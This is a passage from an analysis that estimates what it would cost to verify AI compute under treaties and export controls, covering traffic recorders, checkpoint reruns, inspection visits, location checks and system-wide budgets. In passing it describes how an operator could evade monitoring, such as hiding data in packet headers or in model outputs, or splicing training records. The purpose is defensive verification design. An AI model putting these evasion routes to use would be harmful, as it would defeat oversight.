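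The device would also block some ways of sending secret messages. Each packet of internet traffic has a header with a few numbers that the sender can choose freely, and the device would replace these with random ones. It would release packets on a fixed schedule, so that an operator could not signal by varying the gaps between them.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data center with 100,000 chips that only answers users. They assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and that each token is sent in its own 200-byte packet. That comes to 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the operator would need 45,000 drives costing €22.5 million. The inspectors would have to store the hashes, which would take up another 200 petabytes and cost about €3.6 million at the same price per drive.

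This is a deliberate worst case. Sending several tokens in each package, compressing the data and hashing larger batches could together reduce storage by a factor of a hundred or more. Baker and colleagues also suggest that operators might need to keep users' data for only a few days. Keeping it for a week instead of a year would cut the €22.5 million to about €430,000. Their own rough estimate, based on a $90 drive that holds 2 terabytes, is that storing usage data costs around 0.01% of the cost of running the model, or less.

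The recorder itself looks affordable. A programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using 13% of its circuits, more than the roughly 320 produced in the worst case above. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to monitor trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller amount for parts. With invented numbers, five engineers at $300,000 a year each would cost $750,000 for six months. But the design is still conceptual, and a version fit for a treaty would also need security specialists to spend time trying to break it.

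Recording at the boundary leaves two gaps. An operator could run a secret job and keep the results inside the building, or could hide them in ordinary answers to users. AI systems do not always give the same answer twice, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At a data center with 200,000 chips, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The second gap would close if reruns matched the original answers exactly. Several groups have achieved exact reruns under controlled conditions, but the operator would have to log software versions, random seeds and which requests the chips processed together.

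Taps between servers could reveal more of what happens inside the data center, but they would produce far more data. Baker and colleagues give speeds of around 100 gigabytes a second for these connections, which would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. At the drive price above, storing a year of data from one such tap would cost about €56 million, more than twice the worst-case cost of storing the whole data center's outside traffic. Inspectors would therefore have to keep small random samples. If they kept one part in 100,000, the drives would cost about €560 per tap, or €7 million for one tap on each of the 12,500 servers.

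Even these taps would miss data that chips exchange within a server. That data moves at terabytes a second through proprietary hardware, which manufacturers would have to redesign before anyone could record all of it.

### Storing a training run

For example, a model with one trillion weights, at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Saving it every hour for 90 days would produce 2,160 checkpoints, or 4,320 terabytes of data. That would fit on 155 of the 28-terabyte drives, which would cost €77,500 in total.

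A useful checkpoint is larger than this because it should include what Shavit calls the optimizer state, the extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each weight to work out the next adjustment. If these bring the total to 14 bytes per weight, which is plausible but assumed, the run needs 30,240 terabytes of storage, or €540,000 worth of drives. Servers, electricity and backup copies would add to that, but the drives themselves would cost roughly one ten-thousandth as much as the AI chips.

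There may be many transcripts to store, because Shavit would require one for every training run, however small, on the chips that inspectors sample. Without a transcript, inspectors could not tell whether a snapshot came from a small experiment or a huge model.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

Setting aside 1% of the data center's chips for reruns would make 1,000 chips, or $50 million of hardware, unavailable for other work. If those chips could otherwise earn $2 an hour each, the rate Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, the lost rent would be about $17.5 million a year. Newer chips would presumably earn more.

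That buys less checking than one might expect. It would take 1,000 chips 100 hours to repeat what 100,000 chips did in one hour. Over the 90 days, they could rerun 21 of the 2,160 hourly segments. If the owner had invented 10% of the segments, inspectors would have about an 89% chance of picking at least one of them. If the owner had invented only 1%, the chance would fall to 19%. (This assumes that a rerun always exposes an invented segment.)

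If the owner saved the model every six minutes instead of every hour, each segment would be a tenth as long, and the same 1,000 chips could rerun 216 of them. The chance of catching an owner who had invented 1% of the segments would rise from 19% to 89%. Drives would cost €5.4 million instead of €540,000. To get the same result with hourly checkpoints, the inspectors would need about ten times as many trusted chips, at an extra cost of $450 million. Saving more often is therefore far cheaper than adding chips, as long as it does not slow the training much.

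Random reruns are unlikely to catch an owner who joins records from two separate training runs and presents them as one. Only the segment containing the join would be false, so inspectors who reran 21 of 2,160 segments would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little computing on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. These tests require the owner to have kept every checkpoint.

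Shavit expects the cost to rise in proportion to the computing under inspection, but Cankaya and colleagues point out that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of records, however many records there are. Both can be right, because a secret job of fixed size makes up a smaller share of the records in a larger data center. If the data center becomes ten times larger, the job falls from 0.1% to 0.01% of the records, and inspectors need about 32,000 checks for the same chance of finding it. A treaty that bans training runs above a fixed size would therefore become more expensive to verify as the industry grew.

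Inspectors will also often want their trusted chips to be the same model as the operator's, even though the manufacturer may be helping the operator to cheat. Imitating an AI chip in software is practical only for tiny tests, because it costs around 10,000 times as much as using the real one, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed. An inspectorate that covers data centers with Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips might need a separate set of trusted chips for each.

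*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classes checkpoint reruns as cheap compared with cryptographic proofs, which give much stronger guarantees. Reruns only make it likely that cheating will be detected. Secure modes built into the chips are fast, but they require inspectors to trust the manufacturer.

### Where most of the money would go

Shavit writes that it would be much harder to persuade developers to accept an overhead of 20% for each dollar spent on training than one of 1%. Both percentages are hypothetical. They would come to $1 billion and $50 million if applied to the price of the chips at the illustrative site. The trusted chips alone would use up the whole 1%.

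| Item | Assumption | Cost at the illustrative site |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Hourly for 90 days, 14 bytes per weight | €540,000 for drives |
| Outside traffic, operator's records | Every token for a year, worst case | €22.5 million for drives |
| Outside traffic, inspectors' hashes | One per token for a year, worst case | €3.6 million for drives |
| Trusted chips | 1% of the site's chips | $50 million |
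| Taps between servers | One $4,000 processor per server | $50 million |
| Power meters | One per server | $1.25 million for every $100 of meter price |

Storage is a minor expense unless operators store data very wastefully. Rerunning the work costs far more because it requires the same expensive chips as the original run.

But equipment for every server could cost just as much. The programmable chip in the recorder design costs $4,000, so buying one for each of 12,500 servers would cost $50 million. A finished tap would also need a case, connectors, seals and installation. With one tap per AI chip instead of one per server, the programmable chips alone would cost $400 million. Anyone budgeting to monitor how chips are used should therefore first decide how much work inspectors will rerun, and whether they need a device on every server or only at the entrance to the network.

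### Equipment that operators already own

Operators have commercial reasons to collect much of this information. They have cameras to prevent theft, and they usually bill customers by the chip-hour, so they record how long chips are in use. They can also collect readings from the built-in counters on a whole fleet of chips. Using these records to enforce domestic rules would cost little, since a government can demand the originals and prosecute anyone who falsifies them.

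A foreign inspectorate has no such power, and in the hardest case the host government is helping the operator to cheat. The operator could replay old camera footage, edit the usage records, install firmware that reports false readings, or power extra servers through unmetered cables or a backup generator. These records therefore cannot be the main evidence, but they might still be worth having, because an operator would need to keep all the false versions consistent with each other.

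Replacing the operator's equipment with the inspectorate's own would shift the risk to the operator, because a foreign device attached to thousands of AI servers could be used to steal trade secrets or shut the servers down. Neither side can therefore accept equipment that only the other controls.

### Owning, calibrating and replacing the equipment

Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple device, with a published design that both sides have examined. The operator would watch the devices being made, scan them on arrival and take some apart. The inspectors would use suppliers they trust, put the devices in tamper-evident cases and check a random sample for interference. The devices would stay off the internet, and the inspectors would read them on site with the operator watching, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with its own equipment.

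Taking devices apart is affordable at this scale. If 1% of them had hidden functions, destroying 300 at random would give the operator a 95% chance of finding at least one, and would cost $1.2 million at $4,000 per device. But a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model, and a random sample would probably miss it, so the limits on communication matter as much as the tests.

For the trusted chips, Baker and colleagues would have the inspectorate supply, guard and run the computers, while the operator would control the room around them and check everything that left it, including staff and their storage devices. The room might need metal shielding to block radio signals. With this arrangement, inspectors could trust the results and the operator could keep its data from leaking, but the inspectorate would have to own chips worth tens of millions of dollars in a room the operator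 controls.

Cankaya and colleagues propose splitting control of the recorder's parts between the inspectors and the data-center operator. The inspectors would supply the processor that makes the hashes. A passive splitter, which copies the light in an optical fiber without electronics, would let the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive. Both sides would contribute to the random numbers that the device writes into packet headers, so neither could use them to send a message. This design would require buying some parts twice, but nobody would have to prove that a complicated chip is free of hidden functions.

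Calibration needs joint control for the same reason. Either side could bias the power meters if it set them alone, with the operator making them read low or inspectors making a compliant site appear to break the rules. Both should be present while the chips run a known job and the meters record it. They would have to repeat the test, because chips wear out and conditions change. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which varied in speed by 1–2% with the time of day. At the illustrative site, a 1% error equals the work of 1,000 chips.

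Repairs would keep breaking the seals. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from Meta's published data that there is about one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours a chip runs, or 48 a day among 100,000 chips. Most of these failures would not require a new chip. At the US supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, technicians would replace 450 of the 100,000 chips a year, a little more than one a day. They might therefore have to open and reseal anywhere from about one server a day to several dozen, and each side would want a witness.

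The monitoring devices will fail too. If the operator could replace a broken tap from its own stock, it could install one that ignored certain traffic. Both sides would therefore need to vet spares in advance and keep them under joint seal. The spares should be stored at the site, since a server might otherwise sit idle until a replacement arrived from abroad. The operator could still pay for all this equipment, as long as it did not choose the supplier.

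## The cost of inspection teams

Someone has to visit a data center to check the seals and count the machines. The simplest visits check only where the chips are. Aarne and Grunewald describe one in their proposal for export auditors, the accredited private firms that importers would have to hire. The auditor would visit at random, check that the number of servers is correct, and inspect a few of them more closely.

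Two people could probably count the servers in a morning at a data center that should hold 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers. At each server they picked, they might compare serial numbers with the register, open the case, and check a signed message identifying the chips. They would also ask which company was using the chips, because a forbidden customer can take over a data center without moving anything. They would not need to see any models, data or code.

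Inspectors take the closer look to catch fakes, like the dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. If 125 of the 1,250 servers were fakes, inspectors who opened ten at random would have about a 65% chance of finding one, and they would need to open 29 for a 95% chance. If only 12 were fakes, they would need to open about 275 for the same chance. At ten minutes per server, 29 servers would take one person about five hours, and 275 would take more than a working week. The cost of a visit therefore depends on how small a theft the inspectors are expected to detect.

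### The estimate of $2.5 million per million chips

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 visits a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. The estimate covers checks on the chips' location and the user's identity, but not on what the chips compute.

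If $2.5 million is 0.005% of the purchase price, a million chips cost $50 billion, or $50,000 each. The inspections would cost $2.50 per chip per year. Seventy visits a month is 840 a year, so each visit can cost at most about $3,000, and less if the $2.5 million must also cover offices and management.

To have a 95% chance of finding the diversion within six months, inspectors would need about a 39% chance of finding it each month, assuming that chance is the same and independent every month. The probability of missing it six times in a row would then be 0.61^6, or about 5%. The cumulative chance of detection would be 63% after two months and 78% after three. A smuggler would often have a couple of months before anyone noticed, which is long enough to get the chips across a border and into use.

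Because each month's sites are chosen independently, inspectors sometimes return to a site they have just visited. These repeats mean that 420 visits in six months cover fewer than 420 different sites, but they serve a purpose. An operator who knew that the inspectors would not return for months could safely sell its chips the day after they left.

### Why the size of the sites matters

For inspectors to have a 39% chance of finding a diverted chip each month, their 70 visits must cover data centers that hold at least 39% of the chips. If all the sites were the same size, there could be at most about 178 of them, with roughly 5,600 chips each. Real sites vary greatly in size, and Aarne and Grunewald assume that inspectors would visit sites with more chips more often.

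This helps only if most of the chips are at large sites. Suppose a million chips are split evenly between 20 data centers with 25,000 chips each and 500 with 1,000 each (these numbers are invented). Inspectors make ten visits a month to the large sites and 60 to the small ones. Over six months, they have a 98% chance of visiting each large site but only a 54% chance of visiting each small one. The chance that they visit the site holding a randomly chosen chip is 76%, well short of 95%. To reach 95%, they would need about 180 visits a month, more than two and a half times as many.

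Anyone planning to divert chips would also prefer a small data center that inspectors rarely visit, where the risk in this example is 54%, compared with an average of 76% across all chips. BIS could send inspectors more often to small sites, or to new companies with no obvious customers, but it would then have to pay for more visits or make fewer to large sites.

These figures hold only if a visit to the right building always exposes the diversion. If inspectors opened so few servers that they missed the fakes 35% of the time, they would need 108 visits a month instead of 70 to get the same result. Opening more servers on each visit would usually be cheaper than making another trip.

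### Could a visit really cost $3,000?

Three thousand dollars would pay for one or two local inspectors for a day on site and a day of paperwork. Aarne and Grunewald suggest that testing companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas could do the audits. These companies have offices in many countries, so their inspectors might be able to drive to the data center. For a team that has to fly in, $3,000 looks much too low.

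A more cautious budget might allow for three people for four days, including time to travel and write the report. At $1,200 per person per day, their time would cost $14,400, and $5,600 for flights and hotels would bring the total to $20,000 per visit. 840 visits would then cost $16.8 million a year, or $16.80 per chip.

| | Implied by the IAPS estimate | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year per million chips | 840 | 840 |
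| Cost of a visit | About $3,000 | $20,000 |
| Yearly cost per million chips | $2.5 million | $16.8 million |
| Yearly cost per chip | $2.50 | $16.80 |
| Share of a $50,000 purchase price | 0.005% | 0.034% |

Aarne and Grunewald call their estimate an upper bound, since competing auditors would have a reason to find cheaper methods. That seems too confident, because both the number of visits and the price of each could easily be higher. But their main point, that inspections would cost little compared with the chips, still holds. A visit would have to cost almost $600,000 before the yearly bill reached 1% of the price of the chips. Even with 180 visits a month at $20,000 each, inspections would cost about $43 per chip per year, less than 0.1% of the chip's price.

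Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association and other industry groups have called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "burdensome". On these numbers, the fee for visits would be a small burden for someone buying $50,000 chips. Operators would also have other costs, such as staff time to escort inspectors and downtime for the servers they open. These costs should also be small if a visit takes a day or two, although they would be a greater burden for a company with many small sites.

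The audit fees do not include the government's costs. Under the proposal, BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and deal with the violations they report. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that starting the program would take three full-time staff two to five months, and that running it would take 6 to 14 full-time staff. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, running the program would cost $1.2 million to $2.8 million a year. For the first million chips, supervising the auditors could cost about as much as the audits at the IAPS price.

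### What BIS can do now

According to Aarne and Grunewald, BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year, covering every kind of product under US export controls. They estimate that inspecting a million AI chips would take 840 visits a year, which would use more than half of that capacity. They think BIS currently makes very few routine checks on AI chips.

BIS also has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. If that officer made three visits a week for 48 weeks and did nothing else, they would make 144 visits a year, enough for about 170,000 chips at the proposed rate. The region needs far more visits than that. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire describes Southeast Asia as a massive hub for smuggling AI chips. He says Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth in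 the world for imports of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. In November 2026, BIS introduced license requirements for chips going to those four countries and Brazil. BIS should learn more from the licenses about who is buying chips, but it will also have more buyers to check.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined one type of check, the post-shipment verification, in which an officer visits a foreign customer after the goods arrive. BIS approved 642 of these in China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The United States made about 9.3 million exports to them in that period, or roughly 14,600 for each check. This ratio exaggerates the problem because most exports are not worth a visit, but it shows how few visits BIS can make.

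The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in the agency's computer system. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. The goods in those cases were together worth about $1.75 million, the price of only 35 AI chips at $50,000 each. In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had made the visit but office staff had not finished the paperwork. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, although the rules give specialists five or ten days to submit the results to a supervisor. Because of the delays, BIS failed to open preliminary investigations in five cases, and in 13 cases it left Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results off its watch list.

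BIS managers learned about the 99 open cases from the audit. Their system cannot send reminders, so supervisors must check cases one at a time. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations for closer supervision and plans to replace its computer systems. The audit is good evidence that paying for more visits is not enough, because somebody also has to read the reports and act on them. It does not measure how well BIS checks AI chips, because it covers all kinds of goods and only China and Hong Kong, whereas smugglers often get AI chips by having them shipped legally to a third country first.

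The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, 44% more than the $313 million it requested for 2026, which IAPS urged Congress to approve. The cautious inspection budget of $16.8 million per million chips would take up less than 4% of the new request. But Congress might not grant the full amount, and the money also has to cover the agency's other work.

Smugglers can spend a lot too. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that the combined profits from just three smuggling cases reported in 2024 exceeded what BIS spends on enforcement in a year (CNAS 2025). Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $50,000 each, those chips would be worth $22.5 billion. An inspector on a modest salary could be an attractive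 target for bribes, so a serious budget would include a second inspector on each visit and occasional repeat visits by a different team.

### Using location checks to save visits

Monitoring can cover more chips at lower cost if the chips report their locations remotely and inspectors visit only when something looks wrong. In a cost-benefit analysis of export enforcement, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that location checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections, and concluded that the best system would probably combine location checks with a small number of inspections. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, dates the finding to September 2026 and says that CSET also judged location checks the cheapest option.

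Whether location checks are cheaper depends on the number of chips and the price of a visit. The servers cost about the same for any number of chips, but more chips require more visits. The table below uses Avellar and Grunewald's range of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, and a price of $20,000 per visit. It assumes that location checks would cut visits from 840 to 200 a year per million chips. The 200 is a guess meant to cover random visits and visits after a failed check.

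| Chips | Visits only, per year | Location checks and fewer visits, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $3.4 million | $3.3–13.3 million |
| 1 million | $16.8 million | $6.5–16.5 million |
| 5 million | $84 million | $22.5–32.5 million |

For a small fleet, visits alone would probably be cheaper. They would also be cheaper for a million chips if a visit really cost $3,000, since 840 visits would cost $2.5 million, no more than the lowest estimate for the servers. With several million chips and expensive visits, CSET's ranking looks right by a wide margin. Location checks are also faster, because a chip could report every day, whereas the IAPS inspection scheme allows six months to reach a 95% chance of detection.

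The 200 visits could be too few if many chips fail their location checks despite being where they should be, because inspectors will spend their time on false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an intermediate step, in which an auditor directs someone at the data center to walk around with a camera. This costs less than a trip, but the operator could stage the scene or use AI to generate the video. The camera check would be most useful for resolving failed location checks at companies that BIS already has reason to trust. Avellar and Grunewald would keep visits for high-risk exports and for cases where a remote check finds something strange.

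Some visits would be necessary even if every location check worked. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Parts of Singapore are less than 20 miles from data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor, so a check might not detect that a chip had crossed the border, and it would not detect a move to another company's building in the same city. Only a person can find unconnected chips in a warehouse.

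It is also unclear when location checks could replace visits. Nvidia plans to use location verification with non-U.S. cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, but Voltgrid News reports that the company has not given a start date. Infobae reports that the Chip Security Act would accept facility inspections, sworn statements from companies or location checks. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could comply, which Nvidia has not confirmed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has argued that the requirements might be unworkable. Until location checks are in use, BIS would need enough inspectors to work without them.

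### Why it costs more to check what chips compute

Inspectors have counted objects before. Under some nuclear arms treaties, the United States and Russia declared the number, type and location of their weapons and visited each other's sites to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that these visits mostly involved simple measurement. Counting servers takes similar skills, but a count does not show what the chips compute.

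Export controls have a cheap version of this check that relies on documents. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an exporter could compare a customer's stated use for its chips with public records about its business. For example, the exporter should question an order from a furniture company for 10,000 AI chips to design sofas. This comparison tests only whether the stated use is plausible, and can't show what the chips compute after they arrive.

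To verify a training run, an inspector has to interview the developers, read their records and perhaps review their code. Someone also has to calibrate the power meters and run the trusted chips. Few people can tell an honest training record from a good forgery, and AI companies pay them well. An inspectorate would have to compete for these people and vet them carefully, because their work would bring them close to some of the world's most valuable trade secrets.

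Inspectors would also have to stay much longer. At the hypothetical data center with 100,000 AI chips, the trusted chips take more than four days to repeat one hour of a training run, so a one-day visit would end before the first result. Some staff could follow the results remotely, but only if the operator let data about the reruns leave the building, and many operators would refuse.

Repairs are another reason to have inspectors live nearby. If each of the 48 hardware failures a day at a site of this size required opening a server for a half-hour repair, witnessing the repairs would take 24 hours of inspectors' time a day.

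There appears to be no published staffing figure for inspections of this kind. The only one for inspections in the proposals discussed here is the estimate of 6 to 14 people at BIS, who would supervise companies that check location. As a rough illustration, the inspectorate might keep one person at the site around the clock to witness repairs and another to guard the room with the trusted chips. A year has 8,760 hours and one employee works about 1,700 of them, so each post takes a little over five people. Five specialists to run the tests and study the records would bring the team to 15. At $250,000 each per year for salary, housing, travel and training, the team would cost $3.75 million a year.

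The resident team would cost $3.75 million a year, or $37.50 per chip, which is 15 times the IAPS estimate for location visits. Monthly visits to count servers at the same data center would cost $240,000 a year, at $20,000 a visit. The resident team would also be larger than the whole BIS staff that Aarne and Grunewald think could supervise a location program. But its yearly cost would still be less than a tenth of the $50 million that the trusted chips at this site would cost, and less than a quarter even if the team had to be three times as large.

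The number of repairs is the least certain part of the estimate. If technicians opened only one server a day, the inspectorate would not need a full-time witness, and the team would shrink to about ten people costing $2.5 million a year. If the operator wanted its own witness at all 48 openings, it would have to employ another five people at a cost of perhaps $1.25 million, which would not appear in the inspectorate's budget. The inspectorate might also want to move its staff between sites every year or two to keep them from becoming too friendly with the people they check. That would mean more travel, and newcomers would need time to learn how each data center works.

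Resident teams make little sense at small sites. A team of 15 at a data center with only 1,000 chips would cost $3,750 per chip per year, or 7.5% of the purchase price. Traveling teams would be much cheaper. Suppose five specialists visit each of 200 such sites twice a year, for two working weeks each time. That is 20,000 days of work, or about 91 people working 220 days a year. At the same $250,000 each, they would cost around $23 million a year, or $114 per chip. This is still three times the cost per chip at the large site, and each small site would have no inspectors for most of the year.

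During those absences, no inspector could witness a repair. At the US supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a site with 1,000 chips would need two or three new chips between visits, so it could set the affected servers aside until the team returned. If technicians also had to open servers to fix other faults, many more servers could have to wait. Small data centers that do not need to train large models could avoid most of this expense by accepting the slow outside connections that Scher and Thiergart propose.

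## What a whole monitoring system would cost

No one appears to have published a total cost for an AI verification regime. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review still need years of research. Baker and colleagues list the equipment that still needs to be designed or built, but don't total its cost. A rough total for ten million AI chips is still possible, using the component estimates and some guesses.

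### How many chips and how many buildings

Ten million chips is about half of Epoch AI's count of roughly 20 million by late 2025, given in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). It is a smaller share of the chips that exist now. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google-designed TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. These counts are all approximate. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and its totals include chips that owners have retired.

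There is less information about buildings. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reports that Epoch's tracker covered 23 AI data centers in the United States in April 2026. Most were far larger than 100 megawatts. One of the big projects, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in December 2025.

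This estimate assumes that half of the ten million chips are at 50 sites of that size and the other half are at 1,000 sites with 5,000 chips each. With eight chips per server, that makes 1.25 million servers. At $50,000 per chip, the chips cost $500 billion. The estimate spreads equipment costs over four years, the chip replacement period in the Carnegie model, and excludes interest. It treats storage prices in euros as if they were in dollars.

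### Checking only where the chips are

In the tables, "published" figures come from existing estimates, scaled up where necessary. "Derived" figures are calculated from a published figure and an assumption, and "assumed" figures are guesses.

| Location only | Low, per year | High, per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | $0.25 million | $1.25 million | Derived: $1 million per designer, for one designer or five |
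| Servers that time replies | $2.5 million | $12.5 million | Published |
| Visits | $25 million | $168 million | Low published; high derived from 8,400 visits at $20,000 |
| Following up failed checks | $2 million | $25 million | Assumed: 1,000 cases at $2,000, or 5,000 at $5,000 |
| Government supervision | $1.2 million | $28 million | Derived: 6 staff in total, or 14 per million chips, at $200,000 |
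| Chip register | $1 million | $10 million | Assumed: 10 cents or $1 per chip |
| Total | $32 million | $245 million | |

Visits make up most of the total cost in both versions. The low figure is ten times Aarne and Grunewald's estimate and works out at 700 visits a month, which should be enough for this mix of sites. If 50 of the visits went to large sites and 650 to randomly chosen small ones, inspectors would have a 98% chance of reaching any given small site within six months.

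The high total is more than half of the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for all of BIS's work. If location checks made it safe to cut visits from 8,400 to 2,000 a year, the high total would fall to $117 million.

### Adding checks on what the chips compute

| Location plus use | Low, per year | High, per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted chips for reruns | $125 million | $1,250 million | Assumed: 0.1% or 1% of the monitored chips |
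| Electricity for trusted chips | $14 million | $140 million | Derived: 2 kilowatts per chip, 8 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Traffic recorders or taps | $5 million | $1,250 million | Low assumed: one $20,000 recorder per site; high derived: $4,000 per server |
| Power meters | $31 million | $156 million | Assumed: $100 or $500 per server |
| Storage | $74 million | $133 million | Derived from hard-drive prices |
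| Inspectors who check use | $239 million | $830 million | Assumed staffing and pay |
| Research and testing | $10 million | $50 million | Low published; high assumed |
| Headquarters | $20 million | $100 million | Assumed: 100 or 500 staff at $200,000 |
| Location checks, from above | $32 million | $245 million | |
| Total | $550 million | $4,154 million | |

The two versions of the rerun line pay for different amounts of checking. At a large site that saves its model every six minutes, making 1% of the chips trusted gives inspectors an 89% chance of catching a developer who invents 1% of the record. If only 0.1% of the chips are trusted, the developer would have to invent 10% of the record for inspectors to have the same chance. At a site with 5,000 chips, 0.1% is five chips, which could not rerun much. Small operators would probably have to share a trusted data center and let their data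 leave the building.

Electricity is a smaller cost. Epoch estimates that one AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that.

The storage line covers the six-minute saves at the large sites and records of outside traffic at all sites. The figure for traffic records assumes that compression cuts the worst-case volume by a factor of 100 in the low estimate and 10 in the high one.

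Pay is a big uncertainty in the staffing cost. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The low version budgets $250,000 per person, including travel and housing. The high version budgets $1 million for each of about 700 specialists, of whom 250 live near the large sites and 455 travel between the small ones. It also has a full team at each large site to witness repairs.

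Research will continue after the system opens. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspectors to revise their methods continuously, because AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The low figure is IFP's $30 million over three years for a prototype of secure hardware. Neither total includes the unknown cost of putting that hardware on ten million chips.

### The totals in proportion

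| | Location only | Location plus use |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $32–245 million | $0.55–4.2 billion |
| Per chip | $3.20–24.50 | $55–415 |
| Share of the chips' purchase price | 0.006–0.05% | 0.11–0.83% |
| Share of $725 billion in planned investment | 0.004–0.03% | 0.08–0.57% |

The $50,000 chip price may make these shares look too small. In a January 2026 version of its sales data, Epoch AI used an average price of $25,000 for an H100 and about $2,700 for one of Google's cheaper TPUs. All the chips with a listed price in the third quarter of 2024 averaged about $14,400. At that price, the trusted chips would be cheaper too, and the total for location plus use would fall to between $460 million and $3.3 billion, but its share of the purchase price would rise to between 0.3% and 2.3%.

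Newer chips cost more, and the average is low partly because Epoch counts what Google pays its suppliers for TPUs, not what an outside customer would pay. Those prices also leave out servers and buildings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will have two million chips and hardware worth $200 billion, or $100,000 per chip.

The $725 billion is Tom's Hardware's count, after first-quarter earnings, of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues gave figures of $670 billion for the biggest US technology companies and almost $1 trillion worldwide. The high total is about 0.4% of the worldwide figure. The companies may still object to paying. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that investment by these four and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations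 in the third quarter, so they may have to borrow or draw on savings to cover any extra cost.

Covering all 20 million chips in Epoch's count would double every line of the budget except firmware, timing servers, research and headquarters, assuming twice as many sites of the same sizes. Monitoring location alone would then cost $61 million to $476 million a year, and monitoring both location and use would cost $1.1 billion to $8.1 billion.

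### Which assumption matters most

Starting from the low total of $550 million, each of these changes on its own would add:

| Change | Added cost per year |
|---|---|
| A tap on every server instead of one recorder per site | $1.24 billion |
| Trusted chips equal to 1% of the monitored chips instead of 0.1% | $1.25 billion |
| Specialists at $1 million each and full teams to witness repairs | $0.59 billion |
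| Visits at $20,000 instead of about $3,000 | $0.14 billion |

The first two are almost equal, but the number of taps could be much higher. A tap on every AI chip would cost $10 billion a year at $4,000 each. The total therefore depends most on how closely a treaty requires inspectors to watch the traffic inside data centers. Negotiators would decide that, so better price estimates can narrow the range only partly.

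They would also decide which sites to include. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. If use checks applied only to the 50 large sites, the added cost would fall from between $0.5 billion and $3.9 billion to between $0.3 billion and $2 billion. However, the five million chips at the 1,000 small sites would then have no use checks, and Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might link many data centers with around 5,000 chips each to carry out a large training run in secret.

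The total cost also depends on how often inspectors replace the trusted chips. Epoch found that leading chips stay in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release, but for closer to two years when it counted all notable models. If inspectors had to replace their chips every two years to match what developers were using, the high total would rise by another $1.25 billion.

### Lost operating time

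Neither total includes what owners lose when monitoring stops or slows their chips. The Carnegie model assumes that an hour on a GB200 costs $10 and that customers use each chip 70% of the time, so each chip earns an average of $7 an hour. If monitoring took up 1% of the time customers use the chips, the owners of ten million of them would lose $6.1 billion a year, more than the high total for the whole system. At $2 an hour, which Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, and with constant use, the loss would be $1.8 billion a year.

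Losing even 0.1% of computing time, or less than nine hours per chip per year, would cost between $175 million and $613 million. Pausing chips to copy a model's weights or opening servers to check the seals could take that long. There seems to be no published measurement of the total time lost in a large cluster, though it could easily cost more than any item in the budget.

### Delayed openings

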